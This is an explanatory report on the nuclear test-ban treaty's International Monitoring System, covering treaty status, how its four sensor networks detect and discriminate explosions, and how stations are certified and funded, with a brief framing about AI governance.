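# The test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System: how it gathers and shares data, and whether AI monitoring could copy it

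## What the test ban treaty requires and who does the monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. States began signing it in New York on 24 September 1996. It has not yet entered into force, but an organization in Vienna already runs the monitoring system it requires, a worldwide network of instruments that record shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. The organization gives its recordings and technical analysis to every state that has signed, and those states judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. This division of labour makes the system a possible model for agreements in other fields, including artificial intelligence, where governments might be more willing to accept shared evidence than to let a common body judge compliance.

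### What the treaty bans

The earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The nuclear powers went on testing there, as Hall relates in *30 years later* (2026). The CTBT covers all environments, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). It bans nuclear explosions for military "or any other purpose", so a state cannot defend one as an excavation project. It also has no lower threshold, so even a very small nuclear explosion breaks the treaty.

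Because the treaty sets no threshold, its scope depends heavily on what counts as a nuclear explosion. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, says the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the term to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. The ban does not cover chemical explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, set one off underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions.

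The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but every instrument has a level below which it records nothing useful. Kimball accepts that the existing network could miss very low-yield explosions. Even when the network detects a small event, the recordings may not be enough to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The CTBT will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. (A state that signs a treaty declares that it means to join; it agrees to be bound later, when it ratifies.) The negotiators chose states that had formally taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place, and that appeared on at least one of two International Atomic Energy Agency lists, one of states with nuclear power reactors and the other of states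 with research reactors. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, calls them "nuclear-capable states".

Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified the treaty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine that have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

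Outside that group, support is close to universal. Tonga ratified on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so the number of ratifications still needed for entry into force stayed at nine. In April 2011, 153 states had ratified, 35 of them from Annex 2, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) in *CTBTO*. The total has since grown by 26 without bringing the treaty closer to entry into force. The Annex 2 count rose to 36 but returned to 35 when Russia withdrew its ratification.

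The rule in effect gives each of the 44 states a veto. Its advantage is that no nuclear-armed state on the list has to bind itself while a rival on the list remains free to test. A lower threshold would probably have brought the treaty into force long ago, but mostly among states that had no intention of testing. The states that have ratified hold regular conferences on how to persuade the rest to ratify, and the fourteenth was in New York in September 2025. In a declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted, the participating governments regret "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the Annex 2 states that still have to act.

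For now, a de facto moratorium restrains testing, but each nuclear power is free to resume when it likes. The United States last tested in 1992. China and France stopped in 1996, and India and Pakistan each carried out a short series in 1998. Only North Korea has announced nuclear tests this century, six of them between 2006 and 2017.

### Who runs the system, and where the data go

The treaty will create its permanent organization only when it enters into force. To prepare for this, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996. Every state that has signed the treaty is a member, whether or not it has ratified. The members decide policy in plenary meetings, and a Provisional Technical Secretariat in Vienna does the daily work. In July 2025 the Secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries, and the Commission's budget for that year was about $139 million. People commonly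 call the Commission and its Secretariat the CTBTO, although strictly that name belongs to the future organization.

The Commission already runs a full monitoring system, although the treaty is not yet in force. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the treaty requires its verification system to be operational on the day it takes effect. The Secretariat has therefore had to build the network in advance, and its mandate includes operating it provisionally. On-site inspections, in which an international team searches a suspect area for evidence of a nuclear explosion, are possible only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO can record events only from a distance.

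If a country fires a nuclear device in a tunnel, seismometers at a monitoring station, perhaps thousands of kilometres away in another country, record the seismic waves some minutes later. That station belongs to the International Monitoring System (IMS), the network of sensors whose sites the treaty lists. It sends the recording over the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI), the CTBTO's closed network of satellite and land links for monitoring data, to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. The IDC is the part of the Secretariat that receives, analyses and archives the data. Its staff and software compare the signal with those from other stations, work out where and when the event took place, and list it in a bulletin.

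The IDC then makes the recordings and bulletins available to the States Signatories, distributing about 14 terabytes of data and analysis a year, according to the CTBTO. A state usually receives them through a National Data Centre (NDC), an institution it has designated for the task. The NDC's experts can accept the IDC's analysis or redo it from the recordings, and they can add data from their own stations outside the international network. The CTBTO supplies software for this work. The NDC advises its government, which decides what it believes happened and how to respond.

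### The planned network

When complete, the IMS will have 321 stations and 16 supporting laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* breaks down the network by facility type.

| Type of facility | Planned number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | 50 | Records ground motion and sends the data continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 120 | Records ground motion and sends data when the IDC asks for them |
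| Hydroacoustic station | 11 | Picks up sound waves that cross the oceans |
| Infrasound station | 60 | Picks up sound waves in the air that are too low for human hearing |
| Radionuclide station | 80 | Collects radioactive particles from the air; 40 of the 80 are also to measure radioactive gases |
| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | Helps the radionuclide stations to identify what they have collected |

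By July 2026 the Secretariat had certified 307 of these 337 facilities as meeting the network's technical requirements.

More than half of the stations are seismic, because seismology is the method best suited to locating an underground nuclear test and estimating its size. Coyne and colleagues, most of them CTBTO staff, conclude that a secret test would most likely take place underground, where every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been. An explosion in the air would spread radioactive material and strong infrasound, and one at sea would send a clear signal through the water.

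The negotiators used a one-kiloton explosion as a reference when deciding how sensitive the network should be. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Coyne and colleagues describe the figure as notional, used for illustration and for comparing rival designs. It shaped the number of stations and their sensitivity, but it was never a threshold below which testing would be allowed or the network would detect nothing.

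The system was also designed to deliver data and publish the IDC's results quickly, partly because an inspection team has to arrive while there is still something to find. The technical requirements of 1997 give a primary seismic station less than five minutes to get its data to Vienna.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The seismic part of this design is about twenty years older than the treaty. In the 1970s the Cold War powers disagreed over whether a ban on underground tests could be verified, and a comprehensive treaty was out of reach. Sweden suggested a more modest step: scientists would study the technical side of verification while governments continued to disagree about the ban. A Swedish delegate formally proposed this in 1976 to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament. The committee agreed on 22 July of that year, according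 to the experts' progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

This led to the Group of Scientific Experts, a body made up mostly of seismologists that met in Geneva for the next twenty years. Its task was to work out how countries could pool their seismic recordings to detect and identify events, and it tested its ideas in three large exercises called the Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test, or GSETT. By August 1991 it had reached its thirty-second session, with Ola Dahlman of Sweden as chair.

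GSETT-1, the Group's first trial, took place in 1984 and dealt mainly with Level I data. These were readings that an analyst takes from a seismic recording, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, and they were compact enough to send easily with the communications of the time. Level II data were the recordings themselves. With the recordings, a country can repeat the analysis instead of having to trust the original analyst, who may work for the government under suspicion. In 1986 the Soviet Union, long wary of intrusive verification, proposed exchanging Level II data. Today's practice of giving every State Signatory access to the raw recordings follows the same principle.

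GSETT-2 took place before the treaty talks opened in January 1994, so the negotiators could draw on the results of two trials. The third trial, GSETT-3, ran alongside the negotiations. It was an experimental worldwide monitoring system that the Group built explicitly to test concepts for the future IMS. According to the Group's 1996 report to the Conference on Disarmament, *Rapport du Groupe spécial d’experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement*, 60 countries took part and full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995. GSETT-3 was still running when the Group reported.

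The trials covered only seismology, so they could not show how the other three kinds of sensor would perform as a global network. They influenced seismic monitoring directly, and the 1997 requirements for IMS seismic stations even specify the file format that the Group had developed. The trials were also politically useful. Governments on both sides of the Cold War had their own seismologists take part in the exchange well before they were ready to negotiate a ban, and by the time negotiations began, that experience had settled much of the argument over whether data sharing could work.

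### The threats to resume testing

At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other states. The order's meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and some observers thought Trump meant missiles. Russia responded by threatening to resume testing too, and both Russia and China denied Trump's accusation that they had already been conducting tests (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). No state has announced a nuclear explosion since, though the American defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey was still urging Washington to begin testing as late as 20 November 2026 (Bolt, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*,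 2026). The moratorium therefore still holds in early December 2026, but its future is less certain than at any time since the treaty opened for signature.

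## How the four kinds of sensor detect a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a small fraction of a second, and part of that energy travels as waves through the surrounding rock, water or air. The waves can also cross from one medium into another. Coyne and colleagues give the example of an explosion on a boat, which would send sound through both the air and the sea, and some of the underwater sound could turn into seismic waves. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record these waves, and their data can show within hours that something exploded and roughly where, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Confirming that requires the network's radionuclide stations, which take days and may collect nothing useful after a well-sealed underground test.

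### Seismic waves and arrays

A seismometer contains a suspended mass that tends to stay still while the ground moves around it, and the instrument records the ground's motion relative to the mass. The IMS specification requires at least 40 readings a second from a station that measures motion in three directions, with a clock accurate to a hundredth of a second.

An explosion or an earthquake sends two kinds of wave through the Earth's interior. P waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first because they are the fastest seismic waves. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Surface waves, a separate type, spread along the ground and help distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

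The gap between the P and S arrivals gives the distance to the source. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and S waves at 4.8, each second of delay corresponds to 12 kilometres, so a gap of 83 seconds puts the source about 1,000 kilometres away. One station therefore places the source somewhere on a circle around it, and the source lies where the circles from several stations cross. In practice, software solves for the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. It starts from a trial estimate, predicts when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the estimate until the predictions fit the recorded times as closely as possible.

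The result is an ellipse on the map within which the event probably lies. The location is uncertain partly because faint signals are hard to time precisely, and partly because waves travel at different speeds in different rocks and no model of the Earth's interior is exact. Seismologists reduce the error from the models by calibrating them against events whose locations they know. The National Research Council reported that by 2012 new models of Eurasia could place small events within an area of 1,000 square kilometres or less. The treaty allows an on-site inspection to cover at most 1,000 square kilometres.

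Small events are hard to pick out because the ground is always vibrating. The main remedy is an array, a group of seismometers spread over a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres. A wave from a distant event reaches the sensors at slightly different times. The software assumes a direction and speed for the wave, shifts the recordings so that the wave lines up in all of them, and adds them together. With N sensors, the signal in the sum is N times as large, but random noise partly cancels and its typical size grows only by a factor of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by √N. Sixteen sensors give a factor of four, equivalent to 0.6 of a unit on the magnitude scale. The software repeats the sum for many assumed directions, and the one that gives the strongest result shows where the wave came from. Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays.

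The square-root rule holds only if the noise at each sensor is independent of the noise at the others. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, points out that real noise always contains waves that resemble the signal, and these add up in the same way the signal does. The worst case follows a very large earthquake, when strong waves from the main shock effectively prevent the network from detecting anything else for several minutes, over a region that can extend for thousands of kilometres. To hide a test this way, a tester would need a device ready to fire within minutes of an earthquake that nobody can predict.

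Kitov also tested adding computer-generated random noise to a recording before comparing it with the stored signal of an earlier event nearby. The random noise breaks up the part of the background that resembles the signal. Kitov tried this on a Japanese earthquake of March 2022 that struck about two minutes after a smaller one close by. At the station ASAR, the signal-to-noise ratio of the comparison rose from about 42 to 55 when the added noise reached 17 percent of the signal's peak, then fell as Kitov added more. Because the signal was already very clear, this example does not establish how much the method helps with signals that are barely detectable.

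What a station can detect also depends on its distance from the event. P waves weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so a country can monitor a large rival from outside its borders. Closer stations can detect much smaller events, but their recordings are harder to interpret because the waves have passed through the crust and upper mantle, the most complicated part of the Earth. According to the National Research Council, adding stations within 1,600 kilometres improved sensitivity up to tenfold in many continental areas.

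### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists usually give the size of a possible test as its body-wave magnitude, or mb, which they calculate from the height of the first few seconds of the P wave after correcting for distance and depth. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in wave height. For a nuclear explosion firmly buried in hard rock, a standard relation between magnitude and yield is

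mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, trace it to a 1992 paper by Ringdal and colleagues, who drew together earlier work on the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton test there has a magnitude of 4.45. The logarithm of 10 is 1, so a ten-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.20.

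The constant 4.45 applies only where rock carries P waves well. Under Nevada, which is tectonically active, the waves weaken more on the way to distant stations. The National Research Council keeps the slope of 0.75 and varies the constant by test site.

| Test site | mb for 1 kiloton | mb for 10 kilotons | Yield implied by mb 4.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan; Lop Nor, China | 4.45 | 5.20 | 1.0 kiloton |
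| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | 4.30 | 5.05 | 1.6 kilotons |
| Nevada, United States | 4.05 | 4.80 | 3.4 kilotons |

The same reading can therefore correspond to one kiloton in China and more than three in Nevada. Other fits give slightly different magnitudes. An older relation for Nevada, which Khalturin and colleagues quote from Murphy, is 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, which gives 3.92 for 1 kiloton and 4.73 for 10. Even at a known site, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, and ordinary differences between hard rock, salt and wet rock shift the magnitude by about 0.1.

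Ignorance of these regional differences once caused a diplomatic quarrel. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and told Western negotiators that the seismic signal matched that of a five-kiloton explosion at the Nevada site. The American physicist Albert Latter, who had no recordings to check this against, rejected the claim and complained that the Russians "have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues think the Soviet figure is understandable now that seismologists know how much more strongly the same explosion registers in Central Asia than in Nevada.

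Burial depth also affects the relation between magnitude and yield. Past testers buried larger devices deeper to contain the radioactivity, and the slope of 0.75 reflects that practice. If every test took place at the same depth, the slope would be 1.0. The National Research Council uses 1.0 for events below magnitude 4 because it doubts that anyone would fire a tiny device at the shallow depth the usual formula implies. For an event of magnitude 3.45 in Kazakhstan, a slope of 0.75 gives a yield of about 46 tons, and a slope of 1.0 gives 100 tons. The estimates differ only because they assume different burial depths.

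In 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data, the network had a 90 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world. Using the steeper slope, the National Research Council converted that magnitude to a yield of about 220 tons where rock carries waves well and 560 tons where it does not. For Asia, Europe and North Africa the magnitude was 3.4, or 90 and 220 tons. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide figure at 100 tons. All these yields are for a device that sits tightly in the rock, since an explosion in a large cavity sends out a much weaker signal.

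Researchers are still refining the relation between magnitude and yield. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new version from the Soviet Union's civil explosions, whose yields are public. Some of the catalogued locations were wrong by up to 90 kilometres, but correcting them did not change the magnitudes to one decimal place. Yield estimates are therefore much less sensitive to errors in location than to errors about the rock.

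### Telling explosions from earthquakes

On average, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4.0 worldwide, and the number grows roughly tenfold for each unit the threshold is lowered. Almost all are earthquakes. Analysts can distinguish most of them from explosions by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions at once, which produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces stronger S waves and surface waves.

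The best-established test compares mb with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, which is measured from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. For the same mb, an explosion has a smaller Ms than a shallow earthquake. *A Physical Basis for Ms-Yield Scaling in Hard Rock* gives an average relation for 72 nuclear tests of Ms = 2.50 + 0.80 log₁₀ of the yield in kilotons. By this relation, a one-kiloton test would have an Ms of 2.5, nearly two units below its mb of about 4.45 at Semipalatinsk. A ten-kiloton test would have an Ms of 3.3 and an mb of about 5.2 there. Analysts need both magnitudes to apply the test in full, but the surface waves of a small explosion are easily lost in background noise.

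For smaller events, seismologists compare the P and S waves recorded at nearby stations, frequency by frequency. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks (2017)*, a study of North Korea's tests, explains that the overall size of the waves at short range varies too much with local geology to give reliable magnitudes. But P waves from earthquakes lose strength faster towards high frequencies than those from explosions, so the ratio of P to S separates the two better at high frequencies. The National Research Council describes cases in which this worked for explosions of only a few tons. It works less well in places such as the Middle East, where the rock absorbs S waves more strongly than P waves, so a weak S wave may be due more to the rock it travelled through than to its source.

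Analysts can identify many earthquakes by their depth alone. An event that is definitely more than 10 kilometres down is very unlikely to be an explosion, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. Analysts can work out the depth from waves that travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and arrive shortly after the direct P wave. They still need one of the other tests to distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions.

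Mining poses a different problem because a quarry blast is also an explosion. Khalturin and colleagues estimated that the world's industries used about five million tons of explosives a year, with a few hundred blasts above one kiloton. Miners normally fire a long series of small charges with short delays between them, which breaks rock efficiently and shakes the ground much less. The magnitude is typically 1.5 to 2 units below that of a single well-buried charge of the same total size. If each blast had registered like a buried nuclear test, seismologists would have faced hundreds of suspicious events a year above magnitude 4.5. The actual number of detectable blasts was about a hundred times smaller than such predictions.

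Industry rarely buries a single charge deep and fires it all at once, but such an explosion would be easy to confuse with a nuclear test. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between the strongest signals that chemical and nuclear explosions of equal energy can produce. Seismologists can therefore establish that an event was an explosion and roughly estimate its yield, but they cannot tell from the recordings alone whether it was chemical or nuclear.

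### Sound in the oceans

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for the world's oceans because seawater carries sound very well at one depth. Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure, so it is slowest in a layer between the warm surface and the high-pressure depths, often about a kilometre down. Sound waves bend towards this layer, so those that start near it keep turning back into it and can cross an ocean without losing energy at the surface or the seabed. Oceanographers call the layer the SOFAR channel, for "sound fixing and ranging".

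Six of the stations use hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. Coyne and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an anchor on the seabed and a float below the surface hold each hydrophone in the channel. Three hydrophones form a triangle with sides of about two kilometres, so that small differences in arrival time show the direction of the sound. A cable carries the data to a nearby island. Because the island blocks sound from the far side, most stations have a second triangle off the opposite shore.

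The remaining five stations are ordinary seismometers on steep-sided islands. When sound in the water strikes the island's flank, part of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave called a T phase. These stations are much cheaper than hydrophones but worse at detecting and identifying explosions, and the mix of the two types was a compromise over cost. According to the National Research Council, the IDC does not use the island stations' arrival times to locate events because the error is too large.

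The network is far more sensitive at sea than on land. Across most of the open ocean it can detect less than one ton of explosive, and the worldwide limit is about ten tons. It is weaker where land blocks the sound or where cold water leaves no sound channel. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) names the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where seismic stations on land can compensate by recording waves that pass from the sea into the ground. Noise is also a growing problem. In the north-east Pacific, shipping raised background noise between 30 and 50 hertz by 10 to 12 decibels over four decades, a ten- to sixteenfold increase in power.

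An underwater explosion often sends out a series of pulses, because its hot gas forms a bubble that expands too far, collapses under the pressure of the water and expands again. Software searches the recording for this repetition. An explosion close to the surface may lack it, because the gas escapes into the air. Explosions also produce strong sound from 1 to 100 hertz, whereas most earthquakes produce little above 30. Breaking Antarctic ice, undersea volcanoes and some earthquakes also produce strong sound across this range, so analysts use location to rule out ice and volcanoes. A large chemical explosion would look exactly like a nuclear one, but such explosions are so rare at sea that each would attract close investigation.

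### Infrasound and the wind

Explosions in the air produce sound with a wide range of frequencies. The atmosphere absorbs sound roughly in proportion to the square of its frequency, so high frequencies die away quickly while very low ones can travel for thousands of kilometres. IMS infrasound stations use microbarometers to record tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies between 0.02 and 4 hertz. Each station is an array of at least four microbarometers, usually one to three kilometres apart, and the differences in the sound's arrival time give the direction of the source.

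Wind is the main obstacle to detecting infrasound, because every gust changes the pressure at the sensor. Station builders connect each microbarometer to pipes with many openings spread across the ground. The pressure changes from gusts vary randomly between openings, so they largely average out. An infrasound wave at one hertz is about 340 metres long, so it reaches all the openings almost together and is not averaged out. The pipes reduce the wind noise but don't remove it. *Atmospheric Newtonian Noise May Constrain Third-Generation Gravitational-Wave Detectors (2025)*, which uses IMS data, notes that wind still dominates the typical recordings.

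Warm air and strong winds in the stratosphere also help infrasound stations by bending back to the ground some of the sound that would otherwise be lost to space. The effect is strongest downwind. Around January and July, when these winds are strong and steady, the network can detect smaller explosions than at other times of year, though mainly at downwind stations. In spring and autumn the sound reaches stations in more directions, so the network can locate the explosion more accurately. The National Research Council expected the complete infrasound network to detect a one-kiloton explosion over 90 to 95 percent of the Earth's surface, and explosions of tens of tons where stations are close together.

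Many things other than bombs make infrasound, and false alarms have sometimes been so numerous that the IDC had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing. Fireballs, the bright trails of rocks burning up in the atmosphere, are among the sources most easily mistaken for bombs. *Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (Clemente, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 300 fireballs that cameras had recorded within 500 kilometres of two IMS stations, in Western Australia and California. It matched only 20 with confidence to an infrasound signal. Distance and energy did not explain which ones. One of the matched fireballs was 491 kilometres away and had the energy of only about 67 kilograms of TNT. The paper concluded that the sound's path through the air and the angle of the trail also mattered.

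They estimated energy from the period of the signal, the time one wave takes to pass. Their formula is log₁₀ E = 3.30 log₁₀ P − 1.89, with E in kilotons and P in seconds. A period of one second corresponds to about 13 tons, and a one-kiloton source gives a period of roughly 3.7 seconds. Researchers first fitted formulas of this type to nuclear tests and later found that they also worked well for fireballs. The period therefore cannot distinguish a bomb from a space rock of the same energy, but cameras or a search for radioactivity can.

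### Radioactive particles and xenon

Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms leaves fission products, a mixture of radioactive isotopes that no chemical explosion can make, so only radionuclide monitoring can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The other three technologies measure the amount and form of the energy that reaches them, and conventional explosives can release energy too.

To collect particles, a radionuclide station draws at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for a day, or about 12,000 cubic metres in all. The station then leaves the filter for up to a day while short-lived natural radioactivity decays. Next, a germanium detector measures the filter's gamma rays for at least 20 hours. Every isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the spectrum shows which isotopes the filter has caught. Coyne and colleagues count 84 isotopes as relevant to the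 treaty. According to a CTBTO calculation that the National Research Council reproduces, the network has on average a 97 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton atmospheric test within 14 days.

When a nuclear explosion happens underground, the rock traps the radioactive particles, and the best hope of detecting the explosion is xenon. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything. It can rise through cracks without sticking to the rock, and rain does not wash it out of the air. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 26 of the 40 planned xenon systems. Each system extracts the xenon from at least ten cubic metres of air, a volume that contains less than a millilitre of the gas. It must be able to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre, which means about one atom decaying every 17 minutes in each cubic metre of air.

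The stations measure four xenon isotopes. Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9 hours, xenon-133m of 2.2 days, xenon-133 of about 5 days and xenon-131m of 11.9 days. (The "m" marks a nucleus in a long-lived excited state.) If the gas takes ten days to reach a station, practically none of the original xenon-135 remains and only about 4 percent of the xenon-133m, but a quarter of the xenon-133 and more than half of the xenon-131m are left.

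Reactors release the same isotopes. *Background decomposition of the CONUS+ run 1 data (2026)*, from a neutrino experiment beside a power reactor, reports that noble gases escape when operators open the reactor for maintenance and when they run a test of one of its cooling systems, which they do about every two months. Analysts tell a reactor release from an explosion by the proportions of the isotopes. An explosion creates its fission products in an instant, whereas a reactor runs for months, during which the short-lived isotopes decay and the longer-lived ones build up. The clearest answer comes from a sample that still contains all four isotopes, because much of the evidence is lost once the two short-lived ones have decayed.

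Factories that make medical isotopes cause more trouble. They irradiate uranium briefly and dissolve it soon afterwards, which releases young xenon much like that from a bomb. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle (2020)* notes that their emissions can have isotope ratios indistinguishable from those of a nuclear explosion. According to the National Research Council, a few samples each year reach the highest of the IDC's five alert levels for innocent reasons of this kind. Xenon proves that fission took place, but an analyst must also rule out the plants upwind to prove that it came from a nuclear explosion.

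Atmospheric transport modelling estimates where the radioactive material in an air sample came from. Starting from the time and place of the sample, a computer uses weather records to trace the winds backwards and map the regions from which the air could have come. Samples from several stations narrow the area, and stations that detected nothing rule out places whose air passed over them. The result is usually far less precise than a seismic location, so analysts also run the model forwards from a suspicious seismic event to see which stations any radioactive xenon should have reached and when. If xenon turns up there on the right day, the two kinds of data support each other, and the isotope ratios can give an approximate time for the explosion.

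### When a test leaves nothing to find

A tester can try to keep the gas in by burying the device deep in unbroken rock and carefully plugging the shaft. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers thick, impermeable salt the place where a tester could seal in the debris completely. The National Research Council judged that xenon may be detectable off site in at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more, even when experienced testers conduct them. In a large share of tests, then, xenon could still fail to reach a station in time. The CTBTO calculates that the network has an average 88 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton underground test within 14 days, assuming that a tenth of the xenon escapes promptly, but adding stations would not help if none escapes.

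Gas may still seep out for months afterwards, as falls in surface air pressure draw it up through the cracks. But the xenon is decaying, and after 60 days only about one part in 3,000 of the original xenon-133 is left. Inspectors on site could also search for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. The IMS does not measure argon-37, however, and on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. Detecting the right isotopes can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but a suspicious seismic event may still have been a nuclear test even if none are found.

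None of the four technologies can detect the smallest tests. A state can compress a little plutonium inside a steel vessel and produce a self-sustaining chain reaction that releases less energy than a kilogram of TNT. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated the gamma rays from 66 million variants of such tests and trained a machine-learning model to estimate yield from them. For tests with yields only 100 grams above or below one kilogram, the model correctly identified which side of that threshold they fell on more than 95 percent of the time. But the evidence comes entirely from simulations, which placed the detector 20 centimetres from the vessel, so inspectors could use the method only if the host state let them into the tunnel.

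If one technology misses a larger test, another can detect it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) rated seismic and radionuclide monitoring as major contributors for underground tests, and infrasound as one only for atmospheric tests. The technologies also work at very different speeds. Seismic P waves travel 9,000 kilometres in about twelve minutes, underwater sound takes nearly two hours to go about that far, and infrasound takes almost three hours to travel 3,000 kilometres. The IDC issues its first automatic list of events about an hour after the data come in, but a station can detect radioactive material only after the wind carries it there.

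| Technology | Medium | Delay before a result | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Rock | About an hour | Shallow earthquakes; large chemical explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | Ocean water | One to several hours | Undersea earthquakes and volcanoes; breaking ice |
| Infrasound | Air | Several hours at long range | Fireballs and chemical explosions; wind noise hides weak signals |
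| Radionuclide | Particles and gases in the air | Several days to two weeks; months if gas seeps slowly | Medical isotope plants and reactors |

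## How stations are built, certified and run by their host states

The CTBTO relies on institutions in the host states, such as universities, to run its monitoring stations from day to day. The Secretariat sets the technical standards, checks that each station meets them and pays for much of the upkeep. This gives the hosts a role in running the system, but a government wanting to hide a test would control some of the nearest instruments.

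### From an empty site to a certified station

The newest station in the network is IS54, an infrasound array at Palmer Station, a US research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how the university's engineers built it. They spent several years researching the site, designing the array and working out how to power it and connect it to Vienna. They shipped about eight tons of equipment by way of the Falkland Islands, crossed from Argentina in a 77-foot sailing boat and finished the installation in 20 days. Each of the array's four sites has four hubs, and 24 pipes spread from each hub to reduce wind noise.

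Power was the hardest part of the design. According to the university, an IMS station must be online at least 98 percent of the time, and fuel is hard to bring to Palmer. The engineers chose solar panels and more than three tons of batteries, which meant running the array on half the power that other IMS sites use.

The CTBTO counts a station as installed once construction is complete and testing can begin. It certifies the station only when the station meets all the technical specifications and performance criteria, such as the accuracy of a seismic station's clock or the sensitivity of a xenon system. IS54 began sending data in March 2026 and received its certificate on 5 October. Some stations wait far longer. IS25 on Guadeloupe, installed in 2009, was still uncertified at the start of 2020, according to the conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone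 of 300 Certified Facilities*.

After certification, operators help calibrate the seismic and infrasound stations every year. If a renovation or equipment change significantly affects what a station can detect or the quality of its data, the Secretariat reviews the certificate, a step it calls revalidation. In 2025 it revalidated ten stations and one xenon system.

### Who does the work and who pays

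An operator may run one station or many. The Alaskan group that built IS54 runs 21 others around the world. Operators deal with problems on site, and the Secretariat supports them with training, spare parts and visits by its own staff or contractors. In 2025 more than 130 stations received maintenance or technical help, remotely or on site.

The Commission's budget pays for installing stations and, in most cases, maintaining them. Once a primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound or radionuclide station is certified, its operator can receive money under a contract for "post-certification activities". In August 2025 the CTBTO reported that 170 certified stations and xenon systems had such contracts. It had also introduced standard maintenance plans at 141 stations to keep costs down.

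The United States is an exception because it pays to run its own stations as well as contributing to the common budget. In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, DiNanno calls this "double billing". He puts the US contribution to the common budget at $29 million a year and wants the CTBTO to refund most of what the country spends on its own stations. If the CTBTO agreed, other members would have to pay more or the network would have less to spend.

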